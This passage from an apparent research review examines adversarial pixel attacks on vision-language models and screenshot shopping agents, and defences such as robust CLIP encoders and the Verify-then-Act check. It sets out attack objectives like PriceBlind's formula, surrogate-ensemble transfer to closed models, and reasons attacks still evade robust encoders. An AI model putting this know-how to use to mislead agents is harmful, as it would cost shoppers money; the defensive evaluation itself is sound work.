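The effect is very large, even under a demanding attack. The result clearly shows what a robust encoder can do in the setting it was designed for, though LLaVA-1.5 is now an old model and the test covered captioning, with no agent involved. The robust encoders trained against pixel changes of up to 2/255 also held up fairly well against changes twice that size.

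Schlarmann and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks "are no longer possible" with their encoder is too strong. Even if all 150 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The trials also may not have used the best available attack. In *SLADE*, Hossain and Imteaj later attacked a TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255, which had not failed once in the table above. A short attack at 4/255 again failed in all 20 trials, but one with twenty times as many optimisation steps succeeded in three. The FARE encoder still resisted all 20 of the longer attacks.

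The target sentences were also hard to produce. Most were unrelated to the picture, such as a stock tip for a photo of a train, and the model had to reproduce the target exactly. A merchant usually needs a smaller effect, such as making an agent slightly more likely to pick one towel over another.

In other tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, the attacker only had to make LLaVA's answers worse in any way. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photos, attacks with a budget of 4/255 reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 74.5% to 0% with the original CLIP encoder. With the FARE encoder trained at the same budget, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 30.5%, a loss of more than half of the correct answers. As in Zini and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL, making an answer wrong was easier than forcing a specific wrong answer.

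The same paper shows why a defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. The researchers scored LLaVA's captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people (higher is better). With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 102.4 on clean photos from COCO, a standard image collection. Images altered to attack LLaVA with ordinary CLIP had no visible effect on this version, which scored 105.3 on a smaller sample. Images altered to attack LLaVA with the FARE encoder lowered the score to 40.9.

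Results are less clear for changes much larger than the training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether images altered by up to 16/255 would make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. The altered images raised the number of harmful answers from 12 to 24 with original CLIP, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. They call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. Hossain and Imteaj later ran a transfer attack of the same size on the larger LLaVA-13B and found no benefit from FARE, with toxic output in 21.0% of cases against 20.8% for original CLIP. The two tests used different models, attacks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to rely on FARE at four times its training budget.

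### Sim-CLIP, SLADE and AdPO

Several later methods keep FARE's general plan but change what the training compares. In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) replace squared distance with cosine similarity. They argue that squared distance is a poor guide to meaning when vectors have many entries, because distances between related and unrelated images become hard to tell apart. Sim-CLIP passes both the clean and the altered photo through the encoder being trained and increases the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

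Sim-CLIP's encoder could reach a perfect cosine of 1 by giving every image the same embedding, which would make it useless. FARE rules this out because its target comes from a frozen encoder. Sim-CLIP instead uses stop-gradient. The software treats one of the two embeddings as a constant while it adjusts the weights to move the other, then swaps their roles and averages the two losses. When Hossain and Imteaj removed stop-gradient from SLADE, which also uses it, training collapsed, with the loss falling to its minimum almost at once.

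Sim-CLIP's loss gives less reason to expect that the new encoder can simply replace the original. Like TeCoA's, it ignores the length of the vectors, and it has no term that ties the new encoder to the original. Only the starting weights and the short, gentle training keep the two similar. Hossain and Imteaj nevertheless swapped the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest and reported good captions on clean photos, so this may be less of a problem in practice than in theory.

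SLADE's loss has one term that aligns the clean and altered images as wholes, and it adds another that aligns them patch by patch, with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Hossain and Imteaj gave the patch term a weight of 0.6. In their tests, this produced the best captions under attack, and either term alone produced worse ones. Aligning patches suits models like LLaVA, whose language model takes patch vectors as input. It should also suit screenshots, where a product photo or a button occupies only a small area.

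AdPO changes more. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *ADPO*, train the encoder on the text that a vision-language model generates from it. They attach CLIP's encoder to a small language model with 450 million parameters and ask for a description of a photo x and of its altered version z. The description of the clean photo, y₊, counts as the preferred answer, and the description of the altered one, y₋, as the rejected answer. The main part of the loss for each photo is

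−log σ( β log[ p(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x) ] − β log[ p(y₋|z) / p_ref(y₋|z) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a description, and p_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it. β is a constant that sets the scale, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good description becomes more likely for the clean photo and the bad description becomes less likely for the altered photo. A second term makes the good description more likely for the altered photo too. Training changes only the encoder's weights, and developers can then move the encoder into a larger model.

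Liu, Gui and colleagues found that training all of the small language model's weights, instead of freezing them, made the encoder perform slightly worse on both clean and attacked images after it was moved to LLaVA-1.5-7B. A likely reason is that the encoder and the small model had adapted to each other in ways that didn't transfer to LLaVA.

The published comparisons make it hard to tell how much the newer methods improve on FARE. The COCO caption scores below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with encoders trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255.

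| Encoder | Score in the Sim-CLIP paper | Score in the AdPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 86.4 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 93.5 | 31.8 |
| AdPO | not tested | 47.6 |

FARE scored almost three times as high in the Sim-CLIP paper as in the AdPO paper. Original CLIP also scored higher under attack in the Sim-CLIP paper, at 13.5 compared with 3.1, so that paper's attack was probably weaker. Under the AdPO paper's attack, Sim-CLIP's lead over FARE almost disappears. AdPO's own lead is substantial, but its inventors did the measuring, and their figures for FARE are identical to those that Schlarmann and colleagues published two years earlier. The comparison is fair only if the two groups' attacks were equally strong.

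When an attacker aims for a specific target sentence, the differences between these methods are too small to matter. Liu, Gui and colleagues report no successes in 100 attempts against AdPO at 4/255 and three against FARE. In one AdPO failure they show, the attack changed a red-shirted woman's white frisbee to a white plate in the model's description. In another, it changed people walking on a busy street to people playing there. AdPO is most vulnerable when the attacker's description is close to the truth. This is a risk for shopping agents, because a merchant's false description will often differ from the true one by a single word.

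*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets a limit on how far each image's embedding may drift, based on how CLIP's original text encoder responds to that image. It also describes earlier methods that match the original model's predictions as well as, or instead of, its embeddings. These methods are all meant to add robustness while preserving CLIP's existing capabilities. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses adversarial training from the start of pretraining, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

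### Which models can take a robust encoder?

A robust encoder can replace the original only if the projector and language model were trained on the embeddings it imitates. A FARE version of CLIP ViT-L/14 works in LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, because both were built around the original CLIP ViT-L/14 and kept its weights frozen. It won't work in a model built around a different encoder, because that encoder's vectors may have a different number of dimensions and their values will represent different things.

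A robust CLIP encoder may not fit even a model that started from the same CLIP encoder and trained it further, because that model's language component has adapted to the changed embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest running FARE after such a model is complete, with the model's own encoder as φ_original. This requires the encoder's weights and some computing time, but not labels or the original training data. If an encoder fits imperfectly, a developer can also retrain the projector, though replacing the encoder is then no longer a simple swap.

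Public robust encoders are mostly versions of CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues released theirs for ViT-L/14, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended FARE to two larger encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. These encoders are useful for research, but most current screenshot agents use different ones.

The method can be applied to encoders other than CLIP. Liu, Gui and colleagues applied FARE and AdPO to Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, which have their own encoders. Under attack, Qwen2.5-VL answered 34.7% of VQAv2 questions correctly with FARE and 48.5% with AdPO. They do not state the size of the attack or how the undefended model did, so these figures show that AdPO did better than FARE but not how much either helped. They also do not announce a public release of the encoders. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public robust encoder for Qwen3-VL,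 GLM-4.6V or Kimi-VL, three of the models that Seip and Hein misdirected with PRAC.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a related result for robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It trains the vision encoder with two aims, which FARE combines in a single term: to keep embeddings of attacked images close to the original embeddings of the clean images, and to keep embeddings of clean images unchanged. The retrained encoder then replaces the original one in the robot's model, without further training of the language model. The attacks are conspicuous patches placed in the scene, not small changes to every pixel, but the paper shows that the encoder can be swapped in a model that controls a robot.

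Only the supplier can replace the encoder in a closed commercial model, but a company that builds an agent on an open-weight model can do it itself. If the company installs a robust encoder and then trains the whole agent on ordinary screenshots, that training changes the encoder's weights and does nothing to preserve its robustness. It would be safer to freeze the encoder during that training or to do the adversarial fine-tuning last.

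FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO all trained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs, while screenshots are full of small text, icons and straight edges. Because FARE needs no labels, a developer could train it on screenshots instead. Attacks that change only one product picture pose no special difficulty for FARE, since its search already allows changes to any or all pixels.

The budget is a bigger concern, because these encoders were trained at 2/255 or 4/255, whereas PRAC used 8/255, VWA-Adv used 16/256 and the malicious image patches used 25/255. Liu, Gui and colleagues tested LLaVA's COCO captions under attacks larger than the training budget of 2/255. With FARE, the score fell from 31.0 at 4/255 to 25.2 at 8/255 and 8.2 at 16/255. With AdPO, it fell from 47.6 to 42.5 and then 20.2 at the same budgets.

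## How much do robust encoders reduce attack success in agents?

Only one published experiment appears to have put robust encoders inside a screenshot agent. Altered product photos made a shopping agent choose the wrong item 82% of the time with its ordinary encoder, 58% with a FARE encoder and 53% with an AdPO encoder. Qian and Kang ran the experiment as part of a study of agents that shop under a price condition, published in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

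### The shopping tasks and the agents

Qian and Kang built a benchmark called E-ShopBench from 200 simulated shopping pages: 80 for Amazon, 60 for eBay and 60 for Taobao. Each scenario pairs a cheap item ($10 to $50) with an expensive one ($200 to $2,000). The user asks for the cheapest option, and the attacker wants the agent to click the expensive one.

The expensive item costs at least four times as much as the cheap one, so an agent that reads both prices can choose easily. The displayed prices make the attacker's job harder than in Seip and Hein's fashion shop, which showed none, but knowing the page layout in advance makes it easier.

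The two agents, Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent, operate a smartphone from screenshots. Qian and Kang ran Mobile-Agent-v2 on Qwen-VL-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, and AppAgent on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, from early 2024. Both models are several generations old.

### Loosening the link between price and appearance

Qian and Kang's attack is called PriceBlind. They found that simply pushing the agent towards the attacker's item often fails, because the agent reads the price and rejects it. PriceBlind therefore also changes what the photo suggests about the product's value. In the notation used earlier for attacks, with x for the expensive item's photo, δ for the change and E for the encoder, the objective amounts to

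maximise log p_agent(click on the item | task, screenshot containing x + δ) + λ · [ cos(E(x + δ), c) − β · cos(E(x + δ), E(x)) ]

The first term rewards the click the attacker wants. The vector c is the average embedding of 500 photos of plain, cheap goods, such as notebooks and plastic containers. The part in brackets rewards an embedding that is close to c and far from the original photo's embedding, and λ and β set how much each part counts. A shopper still sees the same $499 coffee machine and price, but the photo's embedding is now more similar to those of items that cost a few dollars.

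On Mobile-Agent-v2, the full attack succeeded in 82% of scenarios, compared with 45% using only the click term of its objective and 39% using only the appearance term. On AppAgent, the full attack succeeded in 79%. Without an attack, each agent chose the expensive item in only 4% of scenarios. Tricks that a shopper could see were much less effective on Mobile-Agent-v2, where a "Best Deal" banner succeeded in 32% of scenarios and a pop-up in 45%.

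The user's wording also affected the result. In a supplementary test, PriceBlind succeeded about 68% of the time when the user asked for an item "strictly under $50", 91% when they asked for a "budget-friendly option" and 95% when they asked for the best deal as soon as possible. Qian and Kang warn against comparing these rates directly with the main results. The order is plausible, though, since a product's appearance can influence the choice more when the request is vague.

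Qian and Kang also read the agent's written reasoning in successful attacks. In 45% of the cases they inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but described the item as a basic option or better value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attached a neighbouring item's price to the attacker's product. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and Qian and Kang treat these patterns as symptoms, not proof of the mechanism. Attention measurements inside Qwen-VL are consistent with these patterns. The share of attention on the price text fell from 0.28 to 0.11 under attack, while the share on visual tokens rose from 0.32 to 0.58.

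### Attack success with robust encoders

Qian and Kang tested defences only on Mobile-Agent-v2, with PriceBlind limited to pixel changes of at most 8/255. The table gives attack success and clean accuracy for the undefended agent, the two robust encoders, and a separate checking procedure called Verify-then-Act.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| FARE encoder | 58% | 93% |
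| AdPO encoder | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-Act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-Act with FARE encoder | 9% | 87% |

The paper labels the FARE encoder "Robust-CLIP", after the title of Schlarmann and colleagues' paper. It also cites an unrelated method named FARE, which is for making classifiers fairer, but the results include no row for that method.

Replacing the encoder with FARE cut the attack's successes by about 30%, and replacing it with AdPO cut them by a little over a third. Blurring the images, the better of two simple clean-up methods in the same test, lowered the attack's success rate to 68%. The robust encoders lowered it further, with little loss of clean accuracy.

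Over 200 scenarios, attack success rates of 58% and 53% correspond to about 116 and 106 wrong choices, compared with 164 for the undefended agent. If the runs are treated as separate samples, a rough 95% range for the drop from 82% to 58% is 15 to 33 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-point difference between FARE and AdPO is too small to show which is better.

Some wrong choices would have happened without any attack. On clean inputs, the undefended agent chose correctly 96% of the time and chose the expensive item the other 4%, so all its mistakes were of that kind. If this is also true of the agents with robust encoders, the attack added 78 points to the undefended agent's error rate, 51 points with FARE and 48 points with AdPO. The robust encoders protect the agent slightly better by this measure than by raw attack success rate.

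### Did the attack target the robust encoders?

How informative these figures are depends on whether Qian and Kang prepared new images against each robust encoder or reused those made for the ordinary one. They do not report which. Their description of PriceBlind names only Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 for preparing images, which suggests reuse. But reused images did no visible damage in Schlarmann and colleagues' captioning test of FARE, so it would be surprising if a reused attack still succeeded 58% of the time. PriceBlind's larger budget may account for some of the difference.

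Another experiment in the same paper makes this gap more serious. In a test they call preliminary, Qian and Kang measured how well PriceBlind carried over to SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and InternViT, three image encoders with no adversarial training.

| Encoder | Adversarially trained? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | 82% |
| FARE | yes | 58% |
| AdPO | yes | 53% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | no | 52% |
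| SigLIP-SO400M | no | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | no | 39% |

All three ordinary encoders did at least as well as the robust ones. If Qian and Kang reused the same images throughout, the robust encoders gave no more protection than switching to another ordinary encoder would have. Robust training could still be useful. FARE is designed to imitate CLIP's embeddings, so images made against CLIP should carry over to it more easily than to an unrelated encoder. An attacker who prepared new images against SigLIP or InternViT would probably also do much better than in these tests, because those encoders weren't trained to resist such an attack.

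If Qian and Kang did prepare new images for each robust encoder, the comparison with SigLIP and InternViT is meaningless, because the attacker would have targeted some encoders and not others. The 58% and 53% would then measure resistance to an adaptive attack. Either way, they are better treated as lower bounds on a determined attacker's success rate, since a stronger attack can only raise them.

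The white-box attack may not have been as strong as possible. Qian and Kang's attack on Mobile-Agent-v2 succeeded 76% of the time when they optimised the images against Qwen-VL alone, and 82% when they optimised them against Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 together. An attack optimised only against the target's own model should normally do at least as well as one that also has to fool another model. The gap could be due to chance or to incomplete optimisation.

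Qian and Kang also leave unclear how they fitted the robust encoders into the agent. Schlarmann and colleagues released their FARE encoder for CLIP ViT-L/14. Qwen-VL-Chat normally uses a larger encoder, a version of OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG that the Qwen team trained further, so the released FARE encoder can't simply replace it. Qian and Kang don't describe any retraining or new connecting component, and they don't mention training their own FARE encoder. The same problem applies to SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and InternViT. Without these details, other researchers can't tell how much of the drop in attack success came from robustness and how much from other changes to the model.

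In the paper's supplementary results, PriceBlind succeeded 52% of the time when the agent received the page's text and structure as well as the screenshot, which fits the earlier evidence that truthful text gives some protection. It also succeeded 13% of the time when the agent received only the text and structure. This second result raises a question about the measurements, because changed pixels can't reach a text-only agent and its rate should match the rate without an attack. Qian and Kang caution against reading the result as an effect of the altered pictures, but they do not explain it. The text-only agent may have made more mistakes even without an attack.

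### Verify-then-Act

The largest reduction came from Verify-then-Act, in which separate, rule-based software confirms that an action meets the user's critical conditions before the agent may perform it. Qian and Kang describe this method only in outline. For prices, they recommend running optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictured text into characters, separately from the agent's own model.

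The exact procedure is unpublished, but a check of this kind would work roughly like this. A user asks for the cheapest coffee machine, and the agent looks at the screenshot and proposes clicking on one priced at $499. Before the click happens, OCR software reads the prices on the page, which are $499 and $29. A fixed rule allows the click only if the proposed item has the lowest price, so the software blocks it.

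The altered photo may have led the model to rate the $499 machine as good value, but the rule compares only numbers. A limit such as "under $50" would be even simpler to check, because the software would need only one price. A request for a comfortable chair would be much harder to check, because no simple rule can confirm that a chair is comfortable.

Verify-then-Act alone reduced attack success from 82% to 12%, and adding the FARE encoder reduced it to 9%. The paper's abstract attributes the drop below 10% to the combination, but Verify-then-Act alone accounted for 70 of the 73 percentage points. The remaining three points amount to about six wrong choices in 200 scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

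The paper therefore separates the two contributions fairly well, since it reports the encoder alone, the check alone and both together. FARE alone cut the success rate to 58/82 of its original value. If it did the same to the attacks that survived checking, the combined rate would be

12% × 58/82 = 8.5%

which is close to the reported 9%. The figures are therefore consistent with the encoder giving a similar proportional benefit with or without the check, though they are too imprecise to confirm it. Qian and Kang did not test Verify-then-Act with AdPO.

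Verify-then-Act also reduced clean accuracy from 96% to 88%, and to 87% with the FARE encoder. Qian and Kang don't say whether the extra failures were blocked purchases or wrong ones. Misread prices are a likely cause, since a rule that receives the wrong price will block a correct click. A blocked purchase usually harms a user less than a purchase at ten times the price, so the harm from the lost accuracy depends on the mix of the two.

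The 12% and 9% figures also apply only to an attacker who ignores the check. Qian and Kang acknowledge that an attacker could target the OCR software, but they don't report testing this. Wu and colleagues' checking model backfired once the attacker targeted it too. A fixed price rule should hold up better than a second vision-language model, because the attacker has to change the numbers the OCR software reads and not just an overall judgement, but how much better is still unknown.

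### Transfer to closed commercial models

Qian and Kang also used PriceBlind as a transfer attack on three closed models. They prepared the images on open-weight models and asked each closed model for a single click.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Claude-3.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| "Best Deal" banner | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| PriceBlind, prepared on Qwen-VL | 13% | 11% | 9% |
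| PriceBlind, prepared on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Using two surrogates instead of one roughly tripled the success rate. An image that fools two different models presumably relies less on the peculiarities of either, so it is more likely to fool a third. Adding a third and fourth surrogate helped little, raising success on GPT-4o to 43% and then 45%.

These rates overstate the danger to a real shopper because the attacker knew the page layout in advance and the test ended with the first click. A complete agent would usually see the price on the product page and again in the basket, so it might notice the mistake. A longer task could also give the attacker more chances, but Qian and Kang did not test this.

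The tested versions all date from mid-2024, and their suppliers have since replaced them with several generations of newer models. Seip and Hein's images barely affected two newer commercial models, but their attack used a different objective, so this doesn't show that newer closed models resist PriceBlind. The transfer results also provide no evidence about robust encoders.

### Related tests without robust encoders

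Other recent studies of pixel attacks on screenshot agents tested different defences. Seip and Hein tested two kinds of protective prompt, as well as JPEG compression and blurring. They call on developers of open-weight models to show that their models can resist such attacks, for example through adversarial training. Han and colleagues tested image clean-up, defences designed for other attacks on web agents, and random changes to the labels of page elements. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), which introduced Chameleon, tested warning prompts, random noise and a separate language model that compares each proposed action with the user's request. This last defence resembles Verify-then-Act, but relies on a model's judgement instead of a fixed rule.

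An existing attack would make a good test for robust encoders. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return the position to click. They altered the whole screenshot by up to 16/255 and moved the click onto an element of their choice in 44.9% of tasks with OS-Atlas and 62.7% with UGround. At 4/255, on a smaller set of tasks, the attack still succeeded 24.9% of the time with OS-Atlas and 34.7% with UGround.

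In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 stopped every attack of that size from making LLaVA output a chosen sentence. Moving a click may be easier than forcing a sentence, because the attacker only needs to change a few digits of the coordinates. Ran and Zhao tested only JPEG compression and blurring as defences. Testing a robust encoder in OS-Atlas or UGround would show whether the captioning results extend to clicks, but someone would first have to train robust versions of the encoders in these two models.

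*Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) tested adversarial training of a smartphone agent's own model, rather than an encoder made robust to small pixel changes. The attacks placed misleading content in images and interface text, where a person could also read it. Ordinary fine-tuning on smartphone tasks raised the agent's success rate without an attack from 32.3% to 49.5%, but also raised the share of attacks that misled it from 27.9% to 46.4%. When the training included misleading examples, attacks misled the agent 33.0% of the time, and it completed 30% of its tasks under attack, compared with 24.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

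The adversarial training therefore removed most of the vulnerability that fine-tuning had added, but the agent was still slightly easier to mislead than before any fine-tuning. The experiment shows that adversarial examples can help when developers train an agent, but not how the agent would respond to pixel changes that people can't see.

### What partial protection means over several purchases

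A success rate per encounter can make partial protection look better than it is for someone who uses an agent regularly. If each encounter with an altered photo fools the agent with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it is fooled at least once in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a robust encoder reduced attack success to 40%, the chance of at least one wrong purchase over five encounters with the attack would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The 40% is a hypothetical figure, lower than either encoder achieved against PriceBlind. With an attack success rate of 10%, close to the result for Verify-then-Act with FARE, the chance would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

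Over five encounters, the expected number of wrong purchases falls in proportion to the attack success rate, from 2 at 40% to 0.5 at 10%. For small purchases, the total loss matters most, so even partial protection is worth having. If a single mistake could empty a bank account, the chance of at least one successful attack matters more, and at a 10% success rate that chance is still 41% over five encounters, which is far too high.

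Real encounters may not be independent. Some altered photos work much better than others. The success rates of Seip and Hein's attack had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points between product photos. In the extreme case, an average of 40% could mean that four in ten altered photos always fool the agent and the rest never do. An agent that saw the same photo five times would then have a 40% chance of being fooled, but the chance would still be 92% if it saw five different photos.

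Seip and Hein point out that an attacker can also test several altered images beforehand and keep the one that works best. If the agent has open weights and its robust encoder is publicly available, the attacker could run that test on an identical copy of the agent. The photos uploaded to the shop would then succeed more often than the average photo in a benchmark.

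## Why do some altered images still get through?

Robust encoders lowered PriceBlind's success rate but left it above 50%. Some altered images may still work because the attacker changes pixels by more than the encoder's training allowed for, or because a thorough search finds weak points that training missed. The encoder may also have been trained only on photographs, which don't look much like screenshots. Finally, robust encoders may share weaknesses, so an image made to fool one also fools another.

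Researchers have measured the effects of budget, search and shared weaknesses, but only in question-answering models and image classifiers. The explanation about screenshots is mostly inference. No published experiment appears to have separated these causes in a screenshot agent, so how much each contributes there is unknown.

### Attacks larger than the training budget

A toy encoder that outputs a single number shows why the budget matters. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of n pixel values:

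s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who wants to raise s increases every pixel value that has a positive weight and decreases every one that has a negative weight. If each value can move by at most ε, the largest possible shift is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose an encoder has 100 weights of 0.1, which add up to 10. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255 can shift the encoder's output by up to 10 × 4/255 = 0.157. At 16/255, the shift can reach 10 × 16/255 = 0.627. If the agent picks the right product as long as the output shifts by less than 0.5, no attack below about 13/255 can change its choice, but an attack at 16/255 can.

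The number of pixels also matters. An encoder with 10,000 weights of 0.01 has a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of 1, the same as the first encoder. But its weights add up to 100, so an attacker can shift its output by 1.57, three times the margin, by changing each pixel by at most 4/255. For the same norm, spreading the weights over more pixels lets an attacker shift the output further, which is a concern for agents that read high-resolution screenshots.

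But a merchant controls only part of the screenshot. If the merchant's photo supplied 500 of those 10,000 pixel values, the largest shift would be 0.078 at 4/255 and 0.314 at 16/255, neither of which would change the agent's choice.

In this toy model, adversarial training would shrink the weights until the model made the right choice under every change within the training budget. The objective doesn't directly reward making the right choice when the change is four times as large. Real encoders are also nonlinear, so their outputs may shift much faster once an attack leaves the range that training covered.

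Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that differed only in the encoder: ordinary CLIP, FARE, TeCoA or Sim-CLIP. They tested each version at two attack budgets, using 500 VQAv2 questions that all four had answered correctly, and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

White-box attacks at 4/255 succeeded 35.0% of the time with ordinary CLIP and 13% to 14% of the time with the robust encoders. The robust encoders lost most of this advantage at 16/255, where attacks succeeded 33% to 36% of the time, compared with 39.6% with CLIP.

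The attack was fairly weak, however. At 4/255 it left 65% of the answers correct with ordinary CLIP, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack of the same size had reduced LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 to zero, so the true success rates are probably higher throughout. A stronger attack might also reveal a difference at 16/255. Still, the attack used the same objective and number of steps at both budgets, so the sharp rise in its success rate against the robust encoders is good evidence that the larger budget matters.

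Attacks that try to make the model output a chosen sentence show a similar pattern. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained a FARE encoder at 4/255 and put it in LLaVA. For each of 25 photos, they tried to make the model output three target captions. The encoder partly resisted attacks at 4/255, but at 8/255 the attacks largely succeeded again.

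PriceBlind also used a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the largest budget used to train the public FARE encoders. This mismatch probably explains part of the attack's remaining success. Repeating the shopping test at 4/255 with the same encoders would show how much. Developers could also train encoders at a larger budget, but that usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images further.

### Weak points that training misses

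FARE's embeddings still move when an image is altered, even if the alteration is within the limit used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this movement on 500 ImageNet photos. The table gives the average squared distance between each photo's embedding and the original CLIP encoder's embedding of the clean photo, first for clean photos and then for photos altered by up to 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean photo | Altered photo |
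|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |

FARE trained at 4/255 cuts the squared distance that an attack causes with the original CLIP by 91%, from 903.8 to 81.9. The distance itself falls proportionally less, from about 30 to about 9, and some of the remaining distance is there even without an attack.

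These figures are also averages, and FARE's objective is a sum over all training images, so training can leave a few photos poorly protected in exchange for good results on the rest. In a hypothetical set of 100 photos, 99 could have a squared distance of 72 and the last a squared distance of 1,062. The average would still be 81.9, but the last photo would be as easy to disturb as a typical photo with undefended CLIP, and a merchant who tests several photos could find it.

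Distance also doesn't determine how the language model will respond. Suppose a small movement Δ of the embedding changes the score of the attacker's preferred click by g · Δ, where the vector g describes how strongly the language model responds to each entry of the embedding. Then

|g · Δ| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δ‖

FARE shortens Δ. It doesn't change g, because it leaves the language model unchanged, and it doesn't stop the attacker from choosing a Δ that points in the same direction as g.

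The direction in which an embedding moves can greatly affect how much the score changes. Suppose the embedding has 1,000 entries and g has length 1. A movement of length 0.2 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.006 (0.2 divided by the square root of 1,000). A movement of the same length along g changes it by 0.2, about 30 times as much. An attacker who optimises through the projector and the language model is searching for movements like the one along g.

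That attacker needs only one particular action, such as a click on the expensive item, while FARE's training searches for the change that moves the embedding furthest. The attacker's search and FARE's may find different images, and the one that changes the click does not have to move the embedding very far. When two products already have similar scores, a small movement in the right direction may be enough. This would fit AdPO's failures, in which the attacker's false description was close to the truth. But no study appears to have measured g in an agent, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

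FARE's loss also leaves out the patch vectors, which LLaVA takes from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues report that including all the vectors in early experiments took more memory and computing time without improving the results. SLADE's patch-by-patch term did improve captions under attack, so the evidence is mixed on how much leaving out the patch vectors helps an attacker.

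A more thorough search can make an attack much more effective. Schlarmann and colleagues ran two attacks on OpenFlamingo, using the same FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and the same attack budget of 4/255. An attack from an earlier paper lowered the model's caption score on COCO photos to 55.6, while their newer attack lowered it to 21.7. The newer attack was also faster, taking 40 minutes on average instead of about five hours. Testing with only the older attack would have made the encoder seem much more robust than it was.

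Malik and colleagues found a similar effect with FARE in LLaVA. Their stronger attack tries several correct captions or answers as starting points and uses more computation on images that are harder to attack. The table gives average scores over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets.

| Test of LLaVA with FARE | Caption score | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.6 | 48.5% |
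| Basic attack at 4/255 | 55.0 | 30.9% |
| Basic attack at 8/255 | 39.0 | 25.9% |
| Stronger attack at 8/255 | 13.0 | 14.2% |

Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowered the caption score by 16 points, and using a stronger attack at that budget lowered it by another 26. So a robust encoder's score at a given budget depends heavily on the attack, and even the stronger attack may not have found the worst images.

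Malik and colleagues attribute part of FARE's weakness to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to CLIP's, which limits how much training can change the encoder. For agents, a larger unknown is how well attacks designed for them would work against a robust encoder. Nobody appears to have tried Seip and Hein's attention attack, for example, on a model with such an encoder.

### Photographs and screenshots

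FARE and Sim-CLIP were both trained on ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. A 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot has about 41 times as many pixels and may show dozens of separate items. Shrinking it to a height of 224 pixels would leave a 16-pixel line of text about 3 pixels tall, too small for an agent to read a price.

The defence could be weaker on screenshots for two reasons. FARE is trained to keep embeddings stable only on its training images, and that stability may not carry over to other kinds of image. A higher input resolution also gives the attacker more pixel values to change. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 336 by 336 pixels to suit LLaVA, which gives 2.25 times as many values as 224 by 224. In a linear model with equal weights, that increase would raise the largest possible shift in the output by half, if the weights' Euclidean norm and the limit on changes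 to each value stayed the same. Real encoders needn't follow this rule, because training can adjust the weights.

A good argument against this explanation is that the altered part of a shop page is usually a product photo, which is the kind of image FARE trained on, and only its surroundings are unfamiliar. But the photo is much smaller than a training image. If software shrank the screenshot to a height of 224 pixels, a 200-pixel thumbnail would be about 41 pixels wide and cover roughly nine of the encoder's 256 patches, whereas an ImageNet photo fills all of them.

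The published tests show how robustness varies between kinds of images, though they don't include screenshots. Schlarmann and colleagues used the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 as an image classifier and attacked it at 4/255. The classifier chose the class name whose text embedding best matched each picture.

| Images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
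| Everyday objects (CalTech101) | 84.7% | 64.1% | 76% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 56.7% | 30.9% | 54% |
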